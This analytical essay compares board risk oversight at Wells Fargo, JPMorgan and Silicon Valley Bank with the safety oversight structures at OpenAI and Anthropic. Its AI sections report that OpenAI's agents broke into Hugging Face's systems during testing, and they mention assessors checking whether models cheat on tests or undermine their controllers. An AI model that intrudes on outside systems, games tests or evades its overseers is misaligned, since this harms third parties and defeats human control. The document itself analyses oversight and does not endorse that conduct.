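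The evidence for the deleted figure is nonetheless strong, because it comes mainly from emails written at the time. Someone at the May meeting wrote in another email that the committee felt blindsided. The accounts of Hernandez's tough questioning depend more on witnesses' memories. Tolstedt's side is missing because, on her lawyers' advice, she declined to be interviewed. Shearman & Sterling had not previously advised on the matter, and the bank's managers did not see the findings until two days before publication.

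An important claim by Wells Fargo's directors, that the risk committee had "expressly requested" the total number of dismissals, is less secure. In their own chronology, Hernandez asked for the broader context, and Stumpf asked for the numbers, writing that it was his "guess" that the committee would want more supporting information. The committee may have asked in a conversation missing from the chronology. If it never asked, the managers still removed a figure that the chief executive had told them to include, but the directors bear more of the responsibility for not having it.

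The directors did criticise themselves. They concluded that Wells Fargo should have centralised its risk staff earlier, and that the board should have insisted on detailed plans with measurable targets and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. They did not mention that they could have called the head of Internal Investigations.

### The Federal Reserve blames the board

The Federal Reserve judged the board more harshly. Michael Gibson, the Fed's director of supervision and regulation, wrote to the full board on February 2, 2018, that its oversight "did not meet our supervisory expectations" (Gibson 2018, *Performance of the Wells Fargo & Company Directors*). He also cited more recent disclosures, including that the bank had charged hundreds of thousands of car-loan customers for insurance they did not need.

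Gibson and the directors agreed that managers' reports had lacked detail, but they disagreed about who was responsible. The directors mostly said that managers had failed to inform them. Gibson told the board that it had to improve the reports it received. In his view, a board that keeps accepting vague reports has failed at its own job. Their agreement that the reports lacked detail is not independent confirmation, because Gibson took his description of the reports from the directors' investigation.

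The Fed issued an enforcement order against the bank on the same day. It required better governance and risk management, and it barred the bank from growing until those improvements were in place. The Fed also required the bank to replace three directors, according to *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) from ICBA, a trade association of small banks. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that four directors left because of the order. Gibson acknowledged in his letter that the board had already changed a great deal before the order.

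New directors did not solve the problem quickly. Sloan became chief executive in October 2016, after Stumpf resigned, and ran the bank until March 2019. *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), a report by the Republican minority staff of the House Financial Services Committee, is the main source on the board in those years. The staff had access to more than 25,000 internal documents and messages from the board, and concluded that Sloan and his team gave Congress, the public and the board "incomplete and exceedingly optimistic information".

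This time the directors also had warnings from outside the management team, but they continued to support management. Regulators' orders required the board to review the bank's plans for fixing its problems before managers submitted them. Regulators told the Republican staff that the submissions were usually "a plan for a plan" and often late or incomplete.

Karen Peetz, who joined the board in February 2017 and chaired its risk committee, resigned in January 2019, partly because her colleagues would not hold managers to account. She told the staff that the board should have removed some managers sooner, including Sloan, the chief executive. The risk committee had lacked an accurate count before 2016. Peetz understood the problem well enough to want Sloan removed, but she could not get the rest of the board to act.

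The report makes a political argument. It blames regulators under President Obama for missing the scandal and praises those under President Trump. It also argues that Wells Fargo was badly managed, against Democrats such as Maxine Waters, who had called it too big to manage, so its authors had a reason to stress the failings of particular people. They relied on notes of their interviews with regulators, not transcripts, although the agencies checked the passages that used them. Peetz also had her own reputation to protect. Still, the record shows that the plans were late and incomplete, which is hard to explain if the board was demanding good work.

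The disagreement about size matters for other companies because better directors and reporting lines will not help much if a bank can be too large for anyone to know what is happening inside it. The House Financial Services Committee Republicans argued that other large banks had given senior managers a view of risk across the whole firm after 2008, while Wells Fargo had left its businesses to watch themselves. The path of the deleted figure gives their argument some support. Internal Investigations already had the total for the entire division in May 2015, so the bank's size did not prevent it from counting its dismissals.

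Regulators were also a poor second source of information for the board. The Republican staff found that the OCC had received information that sales violations were the leading cause of ethics complaints and dismissals at the bank, but the OCC took no meaningful action. A second source helps directors only if the people involved recognise important information and pass it on.

### What the asset cap changed

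The Fed's asset cap kept Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. A fine punishes shareholders for past conduct, and they can do nothing to reduce it, but the cap cost them more for every year that the bank failed to improve. Even directors who cared only about shareholders therefore had a reason to want better controls.

The cap seems to have cost the bank a lot. Before the Fed lifted the cap, Banking Dive reported a Bloomberg estimate that it had reduced the bank's profits by $36 billion. That estimate depends on how fast the bank would have grown without the cap, which nobody can observe. American Banker puts the penalties and customer compensation from the unauthorised accounts at more than $5 billion.

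The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Because all three were present, it is impossible to say how much the board contributed. The bank had also hired a new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, who led it for most of its time under the cap.

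The order required an outside firm to review the bank's changes before the Fed could lift the cap. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Wells Fargo had bought this review for itself. A reviewer whom the bank pays has some of the same conflict as a risk officer whom a business head can replace. But the Fed also made its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management.

More lenient regulation may also have helped Wells Fargo. Seven enforcement actions against the bank ended in less than five months of 2025, and most of its exits came after President Trump returned to office that January. Some of the work had taken years and may have been ready by then. Still, the timing makes the end of an order imperfect evidence that the underlying problem is gone.

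The consequences for individuals were uneven. By April 2017, the board had cut senior leaders' pay by more than $180 million through forfeitures, clawbacks and other reductions. Stumpf gave up about $41 million in unvested shares, and the board reclaimed another $28 million from him. Tolstedt lost about $66 million in shares and stock options. The OCC brought cases against eleven former executives and collected more than $43 million in penalties, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

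In that last case, the OCC ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million in January 2025, and she appealed. Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025) describes the October settlement that replaced that decision. She paid no penalty, although an OCC spokesperson said the agency had restricted her from working in banking and that she had lost millions of dollars in pay. The OCC also settled with two former internal auditors, for $100,000 and $50,000. It had sought $18.5 million from the three of them.

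The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its 2018 order on March 5, 2026, after a second outside review. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that this left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years. One other public action was still open that month, a formal agreement with the OCC (2024) over weaknesses in the bank's controls against money laundering, including how it reports suspicious activity and checks who its customers are. Without the cap, the bank has grown quickly. Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists assets of $2.28 trillion at the end of June 2026, 15% more than a year earlier.

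## Expertise, time and staff: JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Wells Fargo's risk committee never received a number it needed to judge, but even directors who receive the right numbers need knowledge and time to understand them. In 2007, the year before Lehman Brothers failed, only one of its directors had earlier experience in banking, while others had worked in theatre, broadcasting and acting.

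### How few outside directors have worked in a bank

Lehman's board was not very unusual. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) uses the biographies of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks worldwide from 2000 to 2020. It counts an outside director as experienced if that person had ever been a manager or executive at a bank. The median bank had seven outside directors, one of them experienced. In 2020 the proportion of experienced outside directors was 17% at American banks and 24% elsewhere.

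A bank's home country explained most of the differences in board independence but little of the difference in experience. The researchers think this is because laws and listing rules set firm requirements for independence and weaker ones for expertise. They also found that directors with banking experience held more board seats than others, especially at banks, so they may be in short supply.

### Financial experts and losses in the crisis

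*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) examines whether a bank is safer with more experts on its board. The sample has between 193 and 322 American banks, savings institutions and investment banks a year from 2003 to 2008, each with at least $1 billion in assets.

The study counted independent directors as financial experts if they worked at a financial firm, held a finance job at another kind of company, invested professionally, or taught finance or a related subject. Retired directors qualified through their former jobs. Even by this generous definition, experts made up only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. Two of JPMorgan Chase's 12 independent directors qualified when the financial crisis began.

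The average firm's shares lost 40% between January 2007 and December 2008, and firms with more experts did worse. On a board with ten independent directors, having one more expert in place of a non-expert would correspond to a return about 3 percentage points lower. Among the larger half of the firms, the difference was about 5 points.

The researchers then adjusted for each firm's property loans, mortgage securities and deposits. At the larger firms, a difference of about 4 points remained. Across all firms, they could no longer distinguish the link from chance. They suggest that experts may have been more common at firms with a lot of property lending, but they found no such pattern when they tested this among commercial banks. The fuller model also covered 175 firms instead of 213.

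Firms with more experts already had more volatile shares before the crisis, and the large banks among them had thinner capital. Firms with more experts also had higher stock returns in 2006. This fits the idea that experts supported risks that paid off until the housing market fell. However, the 2006 gain was not statistically clear among the larger firms, where the link between experts and crisis losses was strongest. The evidence for the gain and the loss therefore comes partly from different firms.

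In a 2011 summary of the work, Minton and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Experts may understand better than other directors that shareholders keep the gains from a risky plan and pass some of the losses to others. Or people who know complicated investments well may be more comfortable with them.

A bank that already wanted more risk might also have recruited investors and financiers to its board. Minton, Taillard and Williamson could not rule this out by comparing each bank with its own past, because the boards changed too little from year to year. They also examined whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they proposed, and the published version of their paper, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), reports that this does not explain the results.

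Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found a similar pattern in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, a study of 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better. Cooperative banks belong to their members and have no traded shares, so a wish to please stock market investors probably doesn't explain the extra risk. The researchers suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

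### Why experienced directors may still help

Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At the 398 American banks they studied, the average outside director had spent 8.8 years working in the financial sector or serving on boards there. Banks whose outside directors averaged 3.8 more years of this experience had stock returns about 4 percentage points higher in 2007 and 2008. In the years before the crisis, experience made no measurable difference.

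Banks with more experienced boards also failed less often. Of those above the median of 8.5 years of experience, 1% failed, compared with 4.7% of those below it. These percentages represent roughly two banks and nine banks, so a few cases could change the comparison a lot. The two groups were about equally likely to receive a government bailout, but rescued banks with more experienced directors received less money relative to their assets.

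Both teams measured returns over the same two years, so timing cannot explain why they disagree. Their samples overlap but differ, and Fernandes and Fich adjusted mainly for size and governance, not for the loans each bank held. The teams also defined expertise differently, as these invented directors show.

| Outside director | Financial expert for Minton and colleagues? | Years of experience for Fernandes and Fich |
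|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund manager, new to bank boards | Yes | 0 |
| Finance professor, new to bank boards | Yes | 0 |
| Grocer with 15 years on bank boards | No | 15 |
| Retired banker with a 30-year career | Yes | 30 |

A board made up of the hedge fund manager and the professor would consist entirely of financial experts by one measure and have no banking experience by the other. Only 12% of the experts that Minton and colleagues counted were commercial bankers. Directors who understand finance may therefore encourage risk, while those who have watched banks through earlier downturns may be more careful or cope better with losses. The study of 72 European banks supports the point about experience, since longer banking experience went with smaller losses. But nobody has compared the two kinds of director within one sample.

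Lawmakers chose yet another definition of expertise. The Fed's rule requires one committee member who has managed risk at a large financial firm, which would exclude the grocer and probably the professor. The closest evidence comes from Stulz and colleagues, who found that expertise was associated with fewer bad loans at banks that chose to have a risk committee, but not at banks that were required to have one.

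Some practitioners doubt that the committee needs such a person. In Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012), the consultant Christina Speh argued that the CRO should be the risk expert and that the committee needs smart people who understand the bank's businesses and markets. Bert Otto, an OCC official, mostly agreed, but wanted members who demand data and "keep asking 'Why?'" That may work for lending, where a sensible outsider can follow the answer, but it is harder with a portfolio of derivatives.

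### Directors with too many other posts

Even a director who can understand the papers needs time to read them. Suppose a risk committee meets six times a year for three hours each time. If it spends just over half of that time on regulatory matters, as the chairs who spoke to Stulz and colleagues estimated, about eight hours remain. A committee with a list of 19 noteworthy risks, like the one at Wells Fargo in 2014, could give each risk about 26 minutes a year. Directors also work between meetings, but only if their other commitments allow it.

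Boards' duties have also grown faster than their capacity to carry them out. In *Board Overload*, Eckstein, Shapira and Shillo describe how American regulators gave boards more to oversee after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Jeremy Kress, a law professor and former Federal Reserve lawyer, thinks directors with too many posts are a danger to the financial system. He argues in *Board to Death* (2018) that they withdraw from decisions and seldom challenge managers, and that a crisis at one company can distract them from the others. He thinks this matters more at banks because lenders can withdraw short-term money with little warning and traders can change a bank's risks faster than a board can meet.

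Companies often look for directors who sit on several boards because those people bring contacts and knowledge of how other firms handle similar problems. In 2017, nearly two-thirds of Citigroup's independent directors served on three or more public company boards. The European Union limits how many posts a director of a large, complex bank may hold, but the United States does not.

Kress relies partly on three cases. He argues that overcommitted directors weakened oversight at Wells Fargo and JPMorgan, and that unusually focused directors helped PNC, a regional bank, do well in the financial crisis. Like Stanton with his twelve firms, he knew the outcome at each bank before he judged its board. He claims only that less busy directors would have been more likely to notice and deter wrongdoing, not that they would have prevented it.

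### JPMorgan's risk committee and the London Whale

In early 2012, a trader in JPMorgan's London office built up a very large position in credit derivatives, which are contracts that gain or lose value as borrowers become more or less likely to default. He worked for the chief investment office, a unit with its own chief risk officer. His trades came to dominate the market, and competitors called him the London Whale. JPMorgan announced losses in May that eventually reached about $6.2 billion, and it paid more than $1 billion in fines for inadequate risk monitoring.

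The Fed had not yet finished its rule, but JPMorgan already had a risk committee and a CRO for the whole bank. Bank Director described the committee's three members as the president of the American Museum of Natural History, the chief executive of a manufacturing and technology company, and the president of a family investment company. The third had last worked on Wall Street in 1985, before the market in credit derivatives existed.

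The family investor was James Crown, who chaired the committee. He was also the lead independent director of two other large companies. That winter, Sara Lee, a food company, was looking for a new chief executive and preparing to split off half its business, while General Dynamics, a defence contractor, was facing deep cuts in military spending. Kress treats Crown as the clearest example of an overcommitted director, since neither his committee nor the bank's risk systems detected the growing danger.

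Jamie Dimon, who was both chief executive and chairman, defended the committee. He told senators that the London unit had misinformed senior management, which had then misinformed the directors. According to Bank Director, he said it was "a little unrealistic to expect the risk committee to capture something like this".

Senate investigators disputed part of this account. Staff from both parties wrote the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which makes it harder to dismiss as political than the Republican report on Wells Fargo. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the investigators found that senior managers had heard about the bad bets for months and done little to rein them in. They also accused the bank of ignoring risks and misleading investors. If they were right, the trading unit was not the only part of the bank that failed to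 pass information on.

There were also warning signs inside the bank. The unit exceeded its risk limits, and the bank changed the model it used to measure the unit's risk. A new model can bring a unit back within its limits even if the unit sells nothing. In the earlier example of the office loans, lowering the estimated loss from 10% to 9% would have put them back within the limit. A change of model may be an honest improvement, so a committee needs to see both models' results side by side and know who asked for the change.

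A director with expertise in derivatives would have known to ask for that comparison. They might also have asked how large the position was relative to its market, because a bank cannot sell too large a holding quickly without driving down the price. Rival traders had noticed the position's size, so a director with current contacts in the market might have heard about it without going through JPMorgan's managers.

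Still, the members' backgrounds were probably not the main reason the committee failed. The bank's managers had not given it a clear account of the trades, and even an expert could have done little with the reports it received. The first link in the chain to fail was the third, getting accurate information to the board in time. The members' backgrounds suggest that the fourth link, the ability to judge that information, was weak too, but without the right numbers the committee had no fair chance to show whether it could interpret them. There is also no good evidence that it lacked the will to act, since it did not know there was anything to act on.

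In July 2012, JPMorgan added Timothy Flynn, the recently retired chairman of the accounting firm KPMG, as the committee's fourth member. He brought financial experience, but from auditing rather than trading, and his arrival did not change who wrote the committee's papers.

### Silicon Valley Bank and a risk that directors could understand

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 because of a much simpler problem. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and many had far more in their accounts than the government insured. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), deposits poured in while interest rates were low, and the bank put much of the money into long-term securities. Its managers emphasised growth and did not introduce the controls that growth required.

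A hypothetical bank shows why this was dangerous. It has 92 in deposits and 8 in owners' capital, all invested in bonds that repay in five years. If interest rates rise by 2 percentage points, the bonds will pay 2 less than new bonds each year for five years, so their value falls by about 10, which is more than the owners' capital. The bank makes up some of this loss for as long as its depositors accept the old, low rate.

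| How long depositors accept the old rate | Loss on bonds | Gain from cheap deposits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| One year | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| They leave at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The bank is safe if its depositors stay for five years, but it would have no capital left if they stayed for only one. Its estimate of its risk therefore depends mostly on a guess about how long they will stay. SVB changed the assumptions behind its own estimates of interest-rate risk as rates were rising. A director can question such a change without building a model, by asking how long the bank expects depositors to stay and what would happen if they left sooner.

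SVB's managers also had clear signs of trouble. *Fed's Barr*, an American Banker article on the review led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reported that the bank had failed its own tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis and had no workable plan for raising more. The bank had also removed hedges, contracts that would have offset some of its losses when interest rates rose, because managers were more concerned with short-run profits and a possible fall in rates.

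Dodd-Frank required SVB to have a risk committee, and the Fed's rule required a bank of its size to have a chief risk officer too. SVB had no chief risk officer for months in 2022, which left the committee without its main source of information and without a senior person responsible for challenging the new assumptions. Finding a good candidate takes time, but directors could see the vacancy for themselves. They could have appointed a temporary replacement or hired outside advisers to check the bank's figures.

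Directors' lack of banking experience is a poor explanation for why SVB failed when other banks did not, although more experience might have helped. Several commentators blamed the failure on this lack, as Ferreira and colleagues note, but most American banks have few outside directors who have worked in banking, and most of those banks survived the rise in interest rates. The risks at SVB were also far easier to understand than JPMorgan's derivatives. In his letter introducing the review by the Federal Reserve (2023), Barr described SVB's risks as "basic interest rate and liquidity risk".

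His letter blamed the board for failing to oversee senior leaders and hold them accountable. The directors have a partial defence, because the review also found that managers did not make clear to them how severe the risks were. But managers were not the directors' only source of information. When SVB failed, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks. The count does not show how serious each warning was, but a director needs no training in finance to see that a bank with 31 unresolved warnings is not fixing its problems fast enough.

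Information was therefore a weak link at SVB, as it had been at JPMorgan, but the fifth link also failed. The board had the power to demand a chief risk officer, less interest-rate risk and a plan for the open warnings, or to replace the managers who had not provided them. It did not use that power in time to save the bank.

### The supervisors were slow too

The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable SVB was becoming as it grew. When they did find problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. These supervisors worked full-time, with staff, legal powers and other banks' records to compare with SVB's, and they had no shareholders to please. It may therefore seem unfair to blame part-time directors for missing something that the supervisors also missed.

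This is a good argument against expecting directors to discover every hidden risk. If a team of examiners with access to a bank's records can underestimate its problems, adding one retired risk manager to a committee that meets a few times a year is unlikely to be enough. Examiners and directors may also make the same mistake, because both start from figures that the bank's staff produced.

It is a weaker defence of how SVB's directors handled the problems that supervisors had already found. By then the board only had to make sure that managers responded. The Fed's admission that it acted too slowly also makes its criticism of the board more credible, since it was not simply shifting the blame. And directors can act faster than a regulator. SVB's board could have replaced the chief executive at any meeting, while a regulator usually has to document its findings and give a bank time to respond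 before it can force a change.

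## The outside safety overseers of AI firms and their powers

A federal rule sets out the duties of bank risk committees, and supervisors check whether the committees carry them out. AI firms have mostly designed their own safety oversight. OpenAI has a board committee that can stop it from releasing a model, and agreements with two states protect that power. In November 2026, OpenAI also agreed to let outside researchers examine some of its work from inside the company, after Anthropic had made the same promise.

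### A committee with no duty to shareholders

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a shareholder-owned company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

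OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation and agreed not to oppose it if the company accepted certain conditions. Delaware's attorney general hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser for the review, according to Delaware News (2025), and wanted the safety mission to come before profits. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out that state's conditions.

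One of these terms requires the company's board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides a safety or security matter. The Fed's rule for banks has no equivalent. If it did, the bank director in the earlier example would have to count the deposit insurer's losses and would choose the safe plan.

The rule helps only if the directors recognise a decision as a safety matter. Any decision the committee makes counts as a safety matter. But managers could treat the number of people monitoring a training run as a budget question, which might then never reach the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who had criticised the reorganisation, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it defines "safety and security".

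The table compares the committee with the outside researchers, whom OpenAI calls embedded assessors.

| | Safety and Security Committee | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members? | The nonprofit's board | The assessors' own organisations, often subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Whom do they serve? | The nonprofit, its mission and the public | Their own organisations, under agreements with OpenAI |
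| What may they see? | The chair receives what the company's board receives | The models and records OpenAI has agreed to share |
| What staff do they have? | None publicly known | Their own researchers, such as a team of six from Apollo Research |
| What can they stop? | The release of a model | Nothing |
| Who can enforce their rights? | The nonprofit by contract, and California in court | Mainly the assessors, by complaining to executives or the committee |

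### Mostly the same people on two boards

The memorandum bars the committee's chair from the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, has been chair since before the reorganisation. According to Not For Private Gain, all the nonprofit's other directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026. Most of the nonprofit's directors therefore share responsibility for the company decisions they check.

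OpenAI had to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. That September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. If he has stayed off the company's board, his appointment meets the requirement. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having written this, he is unlikely to approve a weak safety plan out of politeness, and he can judge technical evidence that most directors could not.

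Most of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they cannot be employees or managers, or have any interest that could compromise their judgment. This wording is stricter than the New York Stock Exchange's test, but the board itself decides which directors meet it. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Each runs a company that buys OpenAI's products and that OpenAI features as a customer on its website.

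The stock exchange might not object to either of them. Under its 2% limit on business ties, a director could count as independent even if their firm, with $10 billion in annual revenue, bought up to $200 million of OpenAI's products a year. Such a customer may want reliable models, but it may also want OpenAI to release the next model on schedule.

### What the committee may see

In 2024, OpenAI said its leaders would brief its safety committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee would receive regular technical reports. Most bank risk committees have the same arrangement, and it has the same weakness there, because managers choose what goes into the briefing.

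The memorandum also gives the chair, Kolter, the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information the board regularly gets, and anything else it gets about safety. This prevents managers from telling the company's directors something while keeping it from him, but not from withholding it from both. At Wells Fargo, a right to see the risk committee's papers would have revealed only the incomplete count of dismissals.

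Another clause, which could be much more useful, requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. With that board's backing, the committee could have an engineer repeat a test or have someone interview the people who ran it. However, the right belongs to the nonprofit, not directly to the committee, and any access to research must protect the value of the company's intellectual property. The contract with the details is private.

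The committee needs people with enough time to use that access well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give out grants and run its operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

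The committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced, and the company could lend it staff. But borrowed staff would later return to jobs under the managers whose work they had been checking. Until 2016, thousands of risk employees at Wells Fargo also worked under the managers they were supposed to check.

### From a briefing to a halted release

To see how the committee's powers fit together, suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in June, and its own tests show that the danger is within the company's limits.

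1. Managers brief the committee on the results.
2. One member doubts the tests and asks to see the full records. The managers refuse, but the nonprofit's board decides that the request is reasonable, so the company must hand them over.
3. The records worry the committee. It can require more safeguards or halt the release, even though the model has passed the company's tests.
4. If managers go ahead anyway, the nonprofit can enforce the contract that gives the committee a right of approval. It can also remove the company's directors.
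5. If the nonprofit does nothing, California's attorney general can take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court.

The third step gives the committee an unusual amount of power. In the office loans example, the bank's committee stepped in after managers had broken a limit. OpenAI's committee can step in even if no limit has been broken, which matters because the company writes the limits and could set them too loosely.

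The other steps are less certain. The committee will ask for the full records only if the briefing, or someone outside management, gives it a reason to. In the fourth step, most of the nonprofit's directors would have to act against a company whose board they also sit on. The attorney general has to learn about the dispute before taking it to court.

Stopping a release can also come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee may have had the power to stop those tests, because it oversees development as well as release and its right of approval covers the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

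### Two formal requests for delay

There is now some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified in May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He recalled no resistance from the company. In October 2025, a critic named Weissman had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values.

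This is close to the proof Thomas Stanton wanted bank examiners to ask for: an objection that changed a decision. But Kolter gave few details, so we cannot tell whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether they hurt the company. A company may accept a short delay but resist one that lets a competitor release a model first.

Kolter's testimony was also convenient for OpenAI, which Musk accused of abandoning its nonprofit mission. But he gave it in court, where the company's records could have contradicted him. It is reasonable to accept that the committee has used its power, but it remains unclear whether it would do so when the company had a lot to lose.

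OpenAI has since also assigned the committee to oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wells Fargo's directors had a similar role after its sales scandal. If managers had warned the committee before July, its members would be overseeing an inquiry into their own response to that warning.

### Outside researchers inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise. OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the safety or inner workings of AI models.

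| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI approving which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | A narrower task than METR had proposed |
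| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation are | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These researchers can see much more than an ordinary outsider. OpenAI has agreed to share unreleased models, training records and the output of its monitoring systems, though not all of these with every assessor. Transluce will be able to read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The chains of thought could reveal a plan to cheat on a test even when the final answer looked honest.

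The arrangement still falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions.

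Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

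The rules on conversations with employees are especially restrictive. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose Wells Fargo had had an assessor on these terms in May 2015, and the head of Internal Investigations had mentioned the 2,500 departures to the assessor. If that person was not on the approved list, the assessor would have had to tell the bank before continuing the conversation. The assessor could have published the number only if the bank confirmed it or records proved it. A company needs some protection from rumours and misunderstandings, and the assessor could still have reported that the bank refused to confirm something. But an employee who wanted to pass on bad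 news quietly would have had good reason not to.

Employees at OpenAI may already be wary. The company recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in connection with outside safety work. All three have criticised the new terms, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi that welcomes the assessments but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, and the firings may have been justified, but other employees could still easily conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous.

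### Redactions and a route to the committee

OpenAI may ask assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, even when it supports their conclusions. It cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce may explain how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will also list which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused.

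That list could be valuable, because readers of Transluce's report should at least learn what OpenAI declined to share. Wells Fargo's risk committee had no such list. But the list can only include what Transluce knew to ask for.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take concerns to it directly. The committee will therefore get information that the company's managers did not write. This information is only partly independent, because the managers choose which models and records Transluce can examine. But getting it requires very little work from a part-time committee, whose members could use the findings to decide what to ask for next.

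Payment is another test of independence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. That avoids the objection Senator Warren raised to the outside review at Wells Fargo. Goodfire's independence is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire also helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is closer to consulting than to oversight.

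The time available also limits what outsiders can find. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and acknowledged that the agents' judgment was much worse than a person's. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers published that admission themselves. Apollo has four months inside OpenAI, which is a large improvement, but it has four broad questions to answer in that time.

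### Anthropic's trust and the promises other firms have made

Anthropic has a different kind of overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the company announced it in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic and were to choose their own successors. Their main power was to elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's committee can act on a particular model, whereas a trustee who objected to a release would have to work through the directors.

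On September 29, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a broader commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes it as a promise to "self-police" AI development.

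These resemble what large banks already have, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody could use it to take a firm to court for setting up a committee that met once a year and asked no questions. A bank with such a committee would break the Fed's rule.

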